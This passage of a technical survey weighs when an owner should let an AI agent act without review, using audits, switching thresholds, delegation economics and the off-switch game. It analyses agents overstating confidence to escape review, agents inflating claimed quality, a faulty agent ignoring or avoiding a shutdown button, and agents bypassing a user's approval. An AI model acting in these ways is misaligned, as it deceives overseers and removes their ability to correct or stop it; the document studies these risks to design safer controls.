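The derivation assumes that quality falls at a constant average rate with random fluctuations around it, and that each bit of complexity carries the same penalty. The second assumption is an approximation that holds only near a workflow's current complexity. In simulations over a hundredfold range of μ, the time was almost exactly proportional to 1/μ, with a fitted exponent of −0.99, but the formula overestimated the times by about 20%. Like Azevedo's other simulations, these are only internal checks.

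T is also an average. In this model a few systems last much longer than average, so more than half fall below the target before T. An owner who wants to step in before quality becomes unacceptable should inspect the system well before T.

The shop's reviewer has no time to check 104 of the orders. Releasing them unreviewed is profitable while their error rate stays below 5%. The rate is now 3%, so it would reach 5% in 20 weeks if it rose by 0.1 percentage points a week. To use the formula, the owner needs to know how fast the rate is actually rising, and can measure that only by finding out which unreviewed orders were wrong.

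### Work that nobody checks

Once an agent acts alone, evidence about its performance can stop accumulating. A customer who receives a refund by mistake is unlikely to complain, so a lack of reported errors may only mean that nobody checked. The cases that do get reviewed are poor evidence about the rest, because the rule selected them for being risky.

Review also changes what happens next. If a reviewer blocks a suspicious change of bank details, the shop may never learn whether it was genuine. If the reviewer corrects an early step of a longer task, the record doesn't show what the agent would have done after its own mistake. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a log can show what a stricter rule than the one it was made under would have stopped, but not what a looser one would have allowed, so old logs are better evidence for withdrawing authority than for granting it.

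Their experiment with a coding agent considered two gates that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try again. A log of 7,200 runs could not settle whether either gate was acceptable, because the agent had never faced a refusal and the log therefore did not show how it would respond. Rerunning only the cases a gate would have blocked, starting from saved states, led to the same decisions as a live test with half as many calls to the agent.

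For work that runs without review, the simplest fix is a random audit. The owner picks some unreviewed actions at random and has someone check them thoroughly. Because the choice doesn't depend on the agent's confidence or on how risky the action looks, the error rate in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the rate in all unreviewed work. The owner can instead audit riskier actions more often, as long as each result is weighted by the inverse of its chance of being audited. For example, an audited action that had a 10% chance of being picked counts as ten actions.

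An auditor who catches a share r of errors needs about 3/(r × the permitted error probability) clean audits to support the agent's authority. If the shop wants to renew its evidence every 90 days and its auditors catch 80% of errors, it needs the following audit rates.

| Action | Clean audits needed | Actions in 90 days | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | 24 | 72,000 | 0.03% |
| Supplier order | 1,200 | 16,200 | 7.4% |
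| Change of bank details | 30,000 | 1,800 | Over 100% |

Auditing refunds costs almost nothing, so the shop could do it every week. If the agent ever became good enough to place orders without review, auditing a sample would cost $6,000 a quarter, compared with $81,000 for reviewing every order. Sampling cannot justify giving the agent authority over actions that are both rare and very costly, such as changes to bank details, where even checking every change would not provide enough evidence.

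The figures assume that the audits find no errors. At the present error rate of 1%, 24 audits of refunds would find at least one error about 18% of the time, even though the agent is well within its limit. With 38 audits, the shop could tolerate one error and keep the same level of confidence.

### Incidents that trigger further incidents

An error rate treats each error as a separate event, but an agent that misreads a file may base its next ten steps on the mistake. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this with a Hawkes process, in which every incident temporarily raises the chance of more. They distinguish state incidents, in which the agent gets a fact about its project wrong, from action incidents, in which it attempts something invalid. The rate of incidents of type i is

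λᵢ = μᵢ + (1 − m) Σ Aᵢⱼ (1 + 2u)^(−3/2).

The sum runs over past incidents, where j is an incident's type and u is the time since it happened. The baseline rates μ are 0.35 for state incidents and 0.25 for action incidents. A is 0.4 for incidents of the same type and 0.1 for the other type, and m, between 0 and 1, is how hard someone checks the work. Checking makes incidents less likely to trigger further incidents but does not change the baseline rates.

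With these numbers, an unchecked incident directly causes 0.5 more on average. Those cause another 0.25, and so on, for a total of two incidents including the original. If A were 1.5 times as large, the total would be four.

A project runs for eight units of time and can switch between two modes, at a cost of 0.20 per switch. In the human mode, a person chooses the work and how much to check. This costs 3.25 per unit of time, plus up to 2 for effort. In the agent mode, an AI system that ignores the risk of incidents does the work with almost no checking. This costs 1.5 per unit of time, plus up to 1 for effort. The objective rewards project quality and heavily penalises sudden changes in that quality.

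The person chooses how urgently to switch, and the switch then happens at a random moment. Let G be the expected value of the rest of the project with the person in control, minus its value with the agent in control. With full information, the best rate for taking over is

(G − 0.20)/0.30, kept between 0 and 4,

and the best rate for handing back is the same with −G in place of G. The person should therefore start to take over when G exceeds 0.20 and hand back when it falls below −0.20. In between, whoever has control should keep it.

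G depends on the time left, the project's quality, the incidents so far and the current error in the AI's recommendations, so no threshold on any one of these alone determines when to take over. In a sample run, taking over became more urgent after incidents, and handing back became more urgent during quiet periods. Near the end of the project, G approaches zero because the two modes have little time left to produce different results, so switching isn't worth the fee even after a run of incidents.

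A real supervisor would not know all these quantities. Yan and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train a policy whose only inputs are the project's quality, the recorded incidents and, when the agent is in control, the agent's recommendations. They scored the policy on 4,096 simulated projects from each starting mode, with higher scores being better.

| Policy | Agent starts in control | Person starts in control |
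|---|---|---|
| Approximate optimum with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |
| Learned policy | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Learned policy without the timing of incidents | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Agent in control throughout | −98.1 | – |
| Person in control throughout | – | −96.0 |

Switching control between the agent and a person helped, but only the policy that used the times of past incidents did better than leaving a person in control. When the agent started in control, people held control 46% of the time. This share fell to 1% when incidents were half as contagious and rose to 74% when they were one and a half times as contagious. Raising the fixed cost of human control by 25% cut the share to 14%. Each result comes from a single trained policy, so some of the variation may be due to training.

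The evidence for contagion in real agents is limited. Yan and colleagues predicted the timing and type of errors in coding agents' logs better with a model that included earlier errors than with one that did not. But the test data contained only 52 incidents, 23 of which followed another in the same session, and the researchers call both the labels and the analysis provisional. Errors could also cluster because some tasks are harder than others. Recent errors would then still be a reason to take over, but checking would not prevent later ones as it does in the model.

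The model also assumes that the supervisor sees each incident as soon as it happens. In the shop, a wrong change to a supplier's bank details might go unnoticed until the supplier asks about a missing payment. By then, other payments could have gone to the same account.

### Separate thresholds for granting and withdrawing authority

The gap between −0.20 and 0.20 comes entirely from the fee. Without it, the person should switch whenever the other mode is even slightly better, and control could pass back and forth with every small change in risk. With the fee, the expected benefit of each switch has to cover it, so the person needs one threshold for granting authority and another for withdrawing it.

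Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, find the same structure for a person and a machine that share control of a drone. A handover costs the person h and the machine a further b, so the person should hand over control only if the machine would save more than h + b. To regain control, the person can either agree a handover with the machine, which again costs h + b, or try to override the machine, which costs h and succeeds with probability w. The machine should therefore stay in control until the person would save more than the smaller of h + b and h/w. The paper's theorem states the second condition differently, and in some cases following it leads to a handover that costs more than it saves. For example, with h = 1, b = 0.1 and w = 0.5, it leads to a handover that costs 1.1 and saves 0.5.

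The shop can calculate its thresholds in a similar way. Suppose changing the rule for supplier orders costs $2,000 in testing and staff time, and the owner expects a change to last 30 days, or 5,400 orders. The change must then save at least $0.37 per order to cover that cost. The agent should gain the right to order alone when its error rate falls below 0.29% and lose it when the rate rises above 0.34%. These thresholds are on either side of the single cut-off of 0.3125%.

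This gap is too narrow for the data. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.3125% would make about 17 errors in 5,400 orders, give or take four. Its measured rate would typically range from 0.24% to 0.39%, so chance alone could trigger a switch. The owner needs either a longer record or a wider gap.

A wide gap also costs money. Suppose the agent places orders without review and has an error rate of 0.2%, until a faulty update raises the rate to 3%. Each day without review then costs the shop $7,740 more than a day with review. The owner tracks the average error rate over the past 30 days, and we assume, optimistically, that the owner learns of every error on the day it happens.

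| Withdrawal threshold | Average delay before withdrawal | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34% | 1.5 days | $11,600 |
| 0.5% | 3.2 days | $24,900 |
| 1% | 8.6 days | $66,300 |

A smaller decline may never trigger the rule. With a threshold of 0.5%, an agent whose error rate settled at 0.45% would keep its authority and cost the shop $396 a day more than review would. A wide gap also makes authority depend more on the starting mode. When Yan and colleagues raised the switching fee from half its normal level to double, the difference the starting mode made to the share of time under human control grew from 13 percentage points to 39.

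The two thresholds need not be equally far from the cut-off, because a missing review can do far more harm than an unnecessary one. One rule that reflects this grants authority only when the upper bound on p is below the cut-off, and withdraws it as soon as the average estimate of p rises above the cut-off. An agent that had placed 960 orders without an error would gain the right to order without review, and would lose it if it made three errors in the next 300 or so.

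For the most severe actions, a single error may be enough to justify reducing an agent's authority. An agent that met the error limit for changing bank details would have about a 1% chance of making an error in its first 100 changes, so an error that early is strong evidence that it doesn't meet the limit. Yan and colleagues likewise leave critical incidents out of their switching rule, because a switch that occurs at a random time cannot serve as an emergency stop.

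## Agents with private information or aims of their own

An error rate is less informative about an agent whose choices lean steadily in one direction than about one that sometimes makes mistakes. The shop's ordering agent might regularly buy more stock than the owner would, perhaps because its training rewarded it for never running out, or because the agent's supplier earns a fee on each order. It may also know much more about demand than the owner, because it has read every customer's email that month. Economists have studied since the 1970s how much a principal should delegate to someone who is better informed but has slightly different aims, usually with managers and their staff in mind.

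### Weighing bias against ignorance

Let x be the number of units customers will want next month and y the number the shop orders. The owner's loss is proportional to (y − x)², so large misjudgements matter far more than small ones. An owner who knows only the average of x can do no better than order the average, and the expected loss is then the variance of x, written σ². An agent that knows x but prefers to order b units too many will order x + b, which costs b² every time. The owner should therefore let the agent decide if

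b² < σ².

Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 units, and a wrong order costs one cent times the square of the error in units, so an order that is 100 units out costs $100. A standing order of 500 units then costs $833 a month on average. An agent that over-orders by 100 units costs $100. One that over-orders by 300 costs $900, so the owner would do better with the standing order. The two options cost the same when the agent over-orders by 289 units.

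A limit on the agent's orders can improve on both. Measure units in thousands, so that x runs from 0 to 1, and let b be below one half. With a cap of k, the agent orders x + b until this reaches k, and orders k whenever demand is higher. The expected loss is

b²(k − b) + ∫ (k − x)² dx (from x = k − b to 1) = b²(k − b) + [b³ + (1 − k)³]/3.

Its derivative with respect to k is b² − (1 − k)², which is zero at

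k = 1 − b.

The cap takes effect in months when demand is above 1 − 2b. Average demand in those months is 1 − b, which is what an owner would order knowing only that demand was above 1 − 2b. A more biased agent gets a lower cap, and at b = ½ the cap equals the standing order, so the agent has nothing left to decide.

The loss under the best cap is b² − (4/3)b³. For an agent that over-orders by 100 units, the best cap is 900, which reduces the loss from $100 to $87. An agent that over-orders by 300 units is worth using only with a cap. The best cap for it is 700, which reduces the loss from $900 to $540.

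Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the history of this result. Holmström proved in 1977 that permitting a range of decisions is best in the uniform case above. In 1991 Melumad and Shibano let the bias vary with the state. They found that a range is still best unless the bias is very sensitive to the state, in which case the principal should offer just two options. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, characterised the best set of options more generally and showed that it is a range when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

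In Ball and Gao's own model, the agent must spend effort to find out x. The owner may then gain by forbidding the order that the agent would place if it knew nothing, which is 600 for an agent that over-orders by 100 units. Banning orders close to 600 gives the agent a reason to investigate, because it can no longer place the order it prefers when uninformed. Under some assumptions about the effort required, the owner even prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one, because the biased agent's preferred uninformed order differs from the owner's and the owner loses less by ruling it out. This matters for software only if something discourages the agent from investigating, such as training that penalises long runs.

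### Asking for a forecast instead

The owner could also ask the agent for a forecast and place the order personally. If the owner takes the forecast at face value, the agent gains by adding 100 units to it, and if the owner subtracts 100 to correct for this, the agent gains by adding 200. In a model that Crawford and Sobel published in 1982, only vague messages remain credible. With a bias of 100 units, the agent can credibly convey only whether demand is above or below 300. The owner then orders 650 units if demand is above 300 and 150 if it is below. When demand is exactly 300, the agent wants 400 units, which is halfway between the two orders, so it has no reason to misreport whether demand is above or below 300.

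| Arrangement | Average loss, bias of 100 units | Average loss, bias of 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| Standing order of 500 | $833 | $833 |
| Agent reports, owner decides | $308 | $833 |
| Agent decides | $100 | $900 |
| Agent decides up to the best cap | $87 | $540 |

With a bias of 300 units, no message is credible, and the owner falls back on the standing order. Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that a principal generally does better to delegate than to ask the agent for information, as long as the conflict of interest is small relative to the principal's uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. That finding concerns a principal whose only information is the agent's proposal, so it doesn't count against the shop's reviews, where the reviewer can also open the price list.

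The case for delegation is also weaker when the size of the conflict depends on what only the agent knows. The agent's messages can then carry more information, and either delegating or deciding after hearing from the agent may work better, according to *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026). In the paper's laboratory experiment, a manager and a worker agreed on the best of three projects in three states of the world and disagreed in a fourth. Only the worker knew the state. In theory, the manager should give the worker a free choice if the chance of agreement exceeds 70%, remove one project if it is between about 52% and 70%, and allow no choice below that.

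In the experiment, managers restricted workers more as agreement became less likely. But many managers made the decision themselves and relied on workers' messages, which were more informative than the simplest theory predicts. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests aligned with the managers', and distorted it mainly when those interests conflicted. The experiment is weak evidence about how truthful a software agent would be, because the subjects were people and some people dislike lying.

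### Formal and real authority

An owner can keep the right to decide and still have little control. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, the principal finds out which project is best with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the best project, worth B. An uninformed one approves whatever the agent proposes, which is worth αB on average, where α measures how well their interests match. Leaving out the cost of finding out, the principal's expected gain is

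EB + (1 − E)eαB

with formal authority, and

eαB + (1 − e)EB

without it. The difference is eE(1 − α)B. For given values of e and E, formal authority therefore makes a difference only when both parties are informed and they disagree. A principal with too many decisions to look into any of them holds formal authority while the agent holds the real authority, which is roughly the position of a reviewer who approves every request.

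A principal can gain by giving up formal authority if the agent then works harder. Suppose B = 100, α = 0.6 and E = 0.2. If the agent is informed half the time, a principal with formal authority gains 44. If the agent is informed 80% of the time once nobody can overrule it, the principal gains 52 by delegating, or 50 if the principal also becomes less attentive and E falls to 0.1. A software agent probably doesn't work harder when nobody can overrule it, unless its training produced that reaction, so this argument seems weaker for software than for staff. Aghion and Tirole's warning about communication may apply better to software. When interests differ enough, a subordinate gains by withholding information that a superior might use to overrule the subordinate.

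They also describe an intermediate arrangement, in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can reverse its decision at a cost. The principal reverses the decision only when the loss from the agent's choice exceeds that cost.

### Two kinds of uncertainty with opposite effects

The owner rarely knows b exactly, and the agent rarely knows x exactly. Suppose the agent orders x + b + ε, where ε is a forecasting error that averages zero and is unrelated to the bias. The expected loss from delegating is then E[b²] + Var(ε), and the owner should delegate if

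E[b²] + Var(ε) < σ².

The right-hand side is case uncertainty. On the left, E[b²] is the square of the average bias plus the variance of the owner's beliefs about it. An agent that is equally likely to over-order or under-order by 200 units therefore causes the same expected loss as one that always over-orders by 200. Delegation becomes more attractive as case uncertainty rises and less so as uncertainty about the agent rises.

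Suppose the owner expects the agent to over-order by 100 units, give or take 50, and the agent's forecasts have a standard deviation of 80. The expected squared error of its orders is then 100² + 50² + 80² = 18,900, which costs $189 a month at one cent per squared unit. The agent should handle any product whose demand, by the owner's estimate, has a standard deviation above 137 units. For an established product with a standard deviation of 60, a standing order costs only $36, so the owner should keep the decision. For a new product whose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, a standing order costs $833, so the agent should decide.

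Under a rule that reduces authority as a single "uncertainty" input rises, the owner would do the reverse, handing over the established product and keeping the new one. The agent's forecasts may well be worse for a new product too, but their standard deviation would have to exceed 266 units before the owner should take the product back. A rule needs both quantities as separate inputs, because a change in the situation can raise one more than the other.

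Only some uncertainty about a case favours giving the agent authority. If part of demand depends on next month's weather, which neither party can foresee, the variance from the weather adds the same amount to both sides of the condition and cancels out. The agent's extra knowledge is valuable if the alternative is a standing order, but it may be worth nothing if the alternative is a reviewer who can phone the supplier.

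This affects how to read some of the earlier scores. Pal and Bhattacharya's gate escalates rare and unpredictable situations to a person, which makes sense if that person knows more than the agent but shifts authority to the wrong party if they know less. Dixon's Belief-at-Risk measures the uncertainty that remains after the organisation has used the AI's information. It would reduce the agent's authority even when neither side can resolve that uncertainty, which under squared losses is no reason to prefer the reference recommendation.

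### The gain from overstating confidence

If an agent may act alone whenever its reported confidence passes a threshold, and acting alone is worth something to it, it has a reason to misreport. The agent need not intend to deceive. If training rewards it for finishing tasks, and reviews delay or stop some of them, reports that avoid review will earn more reward.

The Brier score is supposed to make honest reports the best policy. Suppose the agent's true confidence is q and it reports z. Its penalty is (1 − z)² if the action is right and z² if it is wrong, so the expected penalty is

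q(1 − z)² + (1 − q)z² = q(1 − q) + (z − q)².

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero when z = q, so an agent with nothing else at stake should tell the truth.

Now let t be the confidence required to act alone, and let v be the value to the agent of doing so, in the same units as the penalty. An agent with q below t can pass by reporting exactly t, which costs an extra (t − q)². This is worth doing if (t − q)² < v, or

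t − q < √v.

Every agent whose true confidence is within √v below the threshold will therefore report t. Because the penalty is squared, small exaggerations have very little effect on the agent's score. The shop's agent is right about 97% of supplier orders and needs 99.69% to place them alone. Claiming the higher figure would worsen its score by 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corresponding claim about bank details, 99.9875% instead of 98%, would worsen it by 0.0004.

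The owner could raise the required report to t + √v, so that only agents with a true confidence of at least t find it worth claiming. But no report can exceed 100%, so for bank details this works only if √v is at most 0.000125, which means v is at most about 0.000000016. Larger penalties also help, because multiplying them all by M narrows the range to √(v/M). If the agent's supplier pays the penalties and earns $1 each time the agent acts alone, M would have to be $100 million to keep exaggeration within 0.01 percentage points.

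Fining errors is more practical than scoring confidence. If the supplier earns v whenever the agent acts alone and pays v/(1 − t) whenever the action is wrong, acting alone is profitable only if q is at least t. For bank details, the fine is $8,000 for each dollar of v. This assumes that every error is discovered. If only one in five is, the fine has to be five times as large. Dixon's policy avoids the incentive by leaving reported confidence out of the calculation, though the AI can still exaggerate in the probabilities it supplies.

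### Choosing an agent by what it claims

False claims can do more damage when a principal uses them to choose among several agents. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated ten agents with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality to within 0.02. The other three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45, so they claimed higher quality than the other seven. Prakash tested each method of choosing an agent on 100 tasks.

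| Method | Average quality | Tasks that went to an agent with an inflated claim |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest claimed quality | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest verified quality | 0.95 | 0% |

Choosing by claimed quality did worse than choosing at random, which Prakash calls the provenance paradox. The principal always picks the agent with the highest claim, so a single agent that lies enough about its quality gets all the work, however many good agents are available. Choosing by verified quality came close to the maximum because it used the simulation's true values, which no real test can measure so exactly.

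The paradox also depends on the settings. Prakash varied the share of dishonest agents, the size of their exaggerations and the number of agents. Choosing by claimed quality did worse than choosing at random in only 10 of the 36 combinations, mostly those in which at least 30% of agents were dishonest and their exaggerations were medium or large. In the other combinations, claims were still somewhat useful, but always less so than verified quality.

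A small trial with real models is less convincing. It used Claude Sonnet, the smaller Claude Haiku, and a version of Haiku limited to one or two sentences per answer. Prakash assigned the restricted version the highest claimed quality, so no model chose to exaggerate. On ten reasoning tasks, choosing a model by its claimed quality scored 8.90 out of 10, while choosing at random or by verified quality scored 9.30. Sonnet graded the answers, including its own, and ten tasks are too few to establish a difference of 0.4 points.

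Prakash proposes labeling each claim as coming from the agent itself, observed performance, a trusted issuer or an external benchmark. A principal could then ignore claims that agents make about themselves. The labels are only as reliable as the issuers, and the proposal does not yet include a system for checking them. For the shop, an agent's audited record is probably the best substitute.

### The off-switch game

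So far the principal has decided when the agent must ask, but an agent that could bypass this requirement would also need a reason to comply. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a rational agent would let a person stop it. The agent can act at once, wait for the person's decision, or switch itself off. Acting is worth U to the person, who knows this value, and switching off is worth 0. The agent wants whatever is best for the person but is unsure of U.

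Suppose the shop's agent thinks an order has an 80% chance of being worth $100 to the owner and a 20% chance of losing $200, depending on whether the owner plans to drop the product. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × $100 − 0.2 × $200 = $40. If the agent waits, the owner approves the order only if it is good, so waiting is worth $80. In general, the agent's gain from waiting is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

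This gain is never negative when the person is rational, and it is positive whenever the agent is unsure whether U is above or below zero. The person's decision gives the agent information it lacks, and free information can't make a rational decision-maker worse off. If the agent is certain of U, the gain is zero. Uncertainty about U makes the agent less useful, but it also gives the agent a reason to accept correction.

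Human error weakens the agent's reason to wait for the owner's decision. Suppose the owner makes the wrong choice with probability h, whether the order is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $80(1 − h) − $40h, which beats acting at once only if h is below one third. If the agent were 98% sure that the order was good, waiting would be better only if h were below 3.9%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car can judge what it should do better than the child can.

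For an agent whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the gain from waiting as

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(correction).

Here π(U) is the chance that the person allows the action, π′ is its slope, and a correction is a decision that overrides the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is unsure and the person's approval closely tracks the value of the action. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if corrections came at random.

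If a reviewer approves a bad order, the result is the same as if the agent had acted at once, so waiting can be worse than acting only when the reviewer blocks good orders. An agent whose tired reviewer approves everything therefore has no reason to prefer either bypassing review or waiting for it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary patterns of human error. The agent's choice still depends on its confidence in its own decision and in the person's.

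The original game also assumes that the person's attention is free. At 98% confidence, waiting for a perfect reviewer would save the owner $4, which is less than the $5 fee, so an agent acting in the owner's interest should go ahead. This is the earlier cost rule, applied by the agent instead of the owner.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence. An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but a designer can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible, because an underconfident agent is ineffective.

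### Agents with mistaken beliefs about their aims

The argument for deferring fails if the agent considers the wrong set of possible values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. Only the person knows which value applies. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both exceed 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends.

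In 5% of cases, the agent has the error and the true value is −50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No case can be worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the person does. A shutdown button doesn't help, because the faulty agent believes that continuing is worth at least 2 and shutting down is worth nothing. Under those beliefs, no possible fact could justify the person's objection, so the agent ignores the instruction.

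If the designer hard-codes the agent to obey a shutdown instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and then shut down any agent that disobeys. This earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.9. But a faulty agent will avoid the shutdown button if it can find a way to. Carey also considers giving the agent, when it is shut down, the reward it would otherwise expect. This works if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off, and fails if avoiding it leaves the agent even slightly better off.

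Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small, verified module that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors. For payments and file changes, a gateway outside the agent can serve much the same purpose. The off-switch game gives a reason to build agents that are suitably unsure of their aims, but an owner most needs a stop mechanism when the attempt to build such an agent has failed.

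### When each side knows something the other does not

Even an agent with the right aims and accurate beliefs may have reason to act without asking. The original game assumes the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, an agent has code that would delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

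| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. The user then does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the agent runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The gain comes entirely from legacy code on version 1.0, which the user would otherwise have refused. The agent therefore bypasses the user on legacy code, even though both want the same outcome and the user is perfectly rational.

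Garber and colleagues prove that the agent can always defer without loss if the person knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and never needs to defer if the reverse holds. This agrees with the economic models, in which authority should go to whoever has the better information, as long as their aims are close. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can improve the average result but reduce their control. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only whether the version begins with 1 or 2, the agent does best by always asking. If the user sees the full version number, the agent does best by running one type of code without asking, and the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

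Letting the agent tell the user what it knows can remove the conflict. In the first example, if the request includes the type of code, the user can approve exactly the two combinations with a positive value, for an average of 2. The agent then has a reason to ask every time. Partial messages are less dependable. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which adding one possible message changes the best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Their model covers a single decision, with free reviews and a person who makes no mistakes, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. Still, these cases give the shop's owner a reason to require that each request include its evidence, such as the price list the agent used or the email requesting new bank details.

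## Properties a safe rule should have, and where they conflict

Most of the models so far solve one problem each. A rule that handles severe actions sensibly may still work badly when a reviewer is off sick or the agent passes its work to another agent. An owner can judge a whole rule by checking it against nine properties.

In the formal statements below, a is the degree of authority and X is the unreviewed exposure, measured in expected loss. For a rule that sorts actions, a = 1 means the agent acts alone. Asking and not acting both count as a = 0 because the agent decides nothing in either case. Each statement compares situations that are otherwise identical.

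| Property | Formal statement | Quick test |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | If L′ > L, then a(L′) ≤ a(L) | Double the possible loss |
| Reliability | If p′ < p, then a(p′) ≥ a(p) | Halve the agent's error rate |
| Agent uncertainty | If beliefs F′ about p have the same average as F but a wider spread, then a(F′) ≤ a(F) | Delete half the agent's record, keeping the same share of errors |
| Review capacity | If K′ < K, then X(K′) ≤ X(K) | Send a reviewer home |
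| Splitting | If a = 0 for an action, its parts do not all run without review | Submit one large order as fifty small ones |
| Attenuation | A child's authority lies within its parent's, and the children's budgets plus the parent's own spending fit the parent's budget | Have the agent delegate something it may not do itself |
| Self-promotion | a(w, z) ≤ B(w) for every input z that the agent controls, where w is everything else and B is a ceiling | Replace all the agent's reports with the most flattering ones possible |
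| Stability | Once authority has changed, the estimate must move by at least h > 0 before it changes back | Add one error to the record, then remove it |
| Safe default | If an input is missing or no option meets the target, a = 0 | Delete an input, or demand 100% accuracy |

For rules with a continuous degree of authority, stability means a limit on how steeply a can change with the estimate.

### Reasons for the properties

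Severity and reliability are the least controversial. An agent should need a better record to risk $50,000 than to risk $40, and an agent that lost authority by improving would give nobody a reason to improve it. The cost rule has both properties, because it lets the agent act alone only while pL stays below a fixed amount. Srivastava and Sah state the same results for the level of automation A that minimises total cost. They give no separate proof, but a short one exists. Let h(A) be the chance that an error causes harm, and let T(A) be the total cost, which includes p × h(A) × L. At the minimum, the slope of T is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to L gives

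dA/dL = −p h′(A)/T″(A),

which is negative if automation makes harm more likely and the total cost curves upwards. Swapping p and L gives the result for the error probability. In practice, a larger order usually brings in more money as well as risking more, and the extra value may justify an action that the owner would otherwise drop. The severity property doesn't forbid this, because the two orders differ in more than severity.

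An owner who knows little about an agent is more exposed to a bad surprise, and a mistaken grant of authority repeats the same loss many times. A rule that requires a low upper bound on p accounts for this uncertainty, since a shorter record with the same share of errors gives a higher bound. So does the rule for biased agents, which counts the owner's uncertainty about the bias against granting authority. A rule that uses only the average of p ignores the spread at any one moment, and over time it can grant authority sooner when the owner starts out less certain. With the vaguer of the two priors compared earlier, the agent could change bank details after a tenth as many clean runs as with the firmer one. An uncertain owner may have the most to learn from letting the agent try, but can learn much of this from reviewed work, as long as the log keeps what the agent proposed before anyone corrected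 it.

The review-capacity property is needed because a staff shortage is not evidence about the agent. The agent's actions are just as dangerous when a reviewer is out sick. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

This property has a loophole, because a rushed review still counts as a review. The shop's orders and changes of bank details have a combined expected loss of $30,800 a day. If one reviewer hurried through all 200 and caught only 20% of errors, the unreviewed exposure would stay at $320, but $24,640 of expected loss would get past the reviewer, compared with $6,160 at the normal catch rate. Testing reviewers with planted errors, which Reid and colleagues also recommend, would reveal such rushed reviews.

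Splitting and attenuation address attempts to get round a limit by doing the work in pieces or getting someone else to do it. Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may allow each step and still forbid the combination. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not do both in the same workflow. In their framework, each step must therefore pass a test, and the whole sequence must pass another that covers the order of steps, separation of duties and cumulative risk. They also prove that stricter conditions can only shrink the set of allowed actions. The proof excludes revisions that split an action into smaller ones, because these change the list of possible actions.

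*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compares a child's authority with its parent's on five measures: the goal, the phase of the task, the resources, the types of effect and the number of actions. One grant is within another only if it is within it on all five. For many pairs of grants, such as one for reading a local secret and one for contacting a remote service, neither is within the other. Any two grants issued under the same conditions still have a well-defined overlap, so software can cut a child's request down to what the parent holds.

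Self-promotion can defeat the other properties, because even a carefully chosen limit does little good if the agent can talk its way past it. Zhang and Zhang fix a ceiling on authority when the user grants it. Passed tests or a low error rate can activate more authority below the ceiling, but only a new grant from the user can raise the ceiling. They object to letting performance move it because a competent agent may still follow a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* similarly bars an agent from certifying its own evidence or approving its own promotion.

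If the agent can produce by itself the evidence that qualifies it for more authority, the only firm guarantee is the ceiling on that authority. A shop that would let a well-behaved agent place 28 orders a day without review must therefore be able to afford 28 bad orders, a loss of $56,000.

Stability saves the cost of repeated switches and lets staff plan their work. Armesto and Kolb measure it by changing a rule's definition slightly, for example by paraphrasing it, and comparing the two sets of allowed actions:

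stability = 1 − average of (actions that only one version allows ÷ actions that either version allows).

Stability depends on how one measures the sets of allowed actions. Suppose a small change in the estimate of p lets the shop's agent place orders alone. If every action counts equally, 180 of the 980 allowed actions are new, and stability is 0.82. If actions are weighted by severity, the orders account for $360,000 of the $392,000 total, and stability is 0.08. The weighted figure is more informative for an owner concerned about losses.

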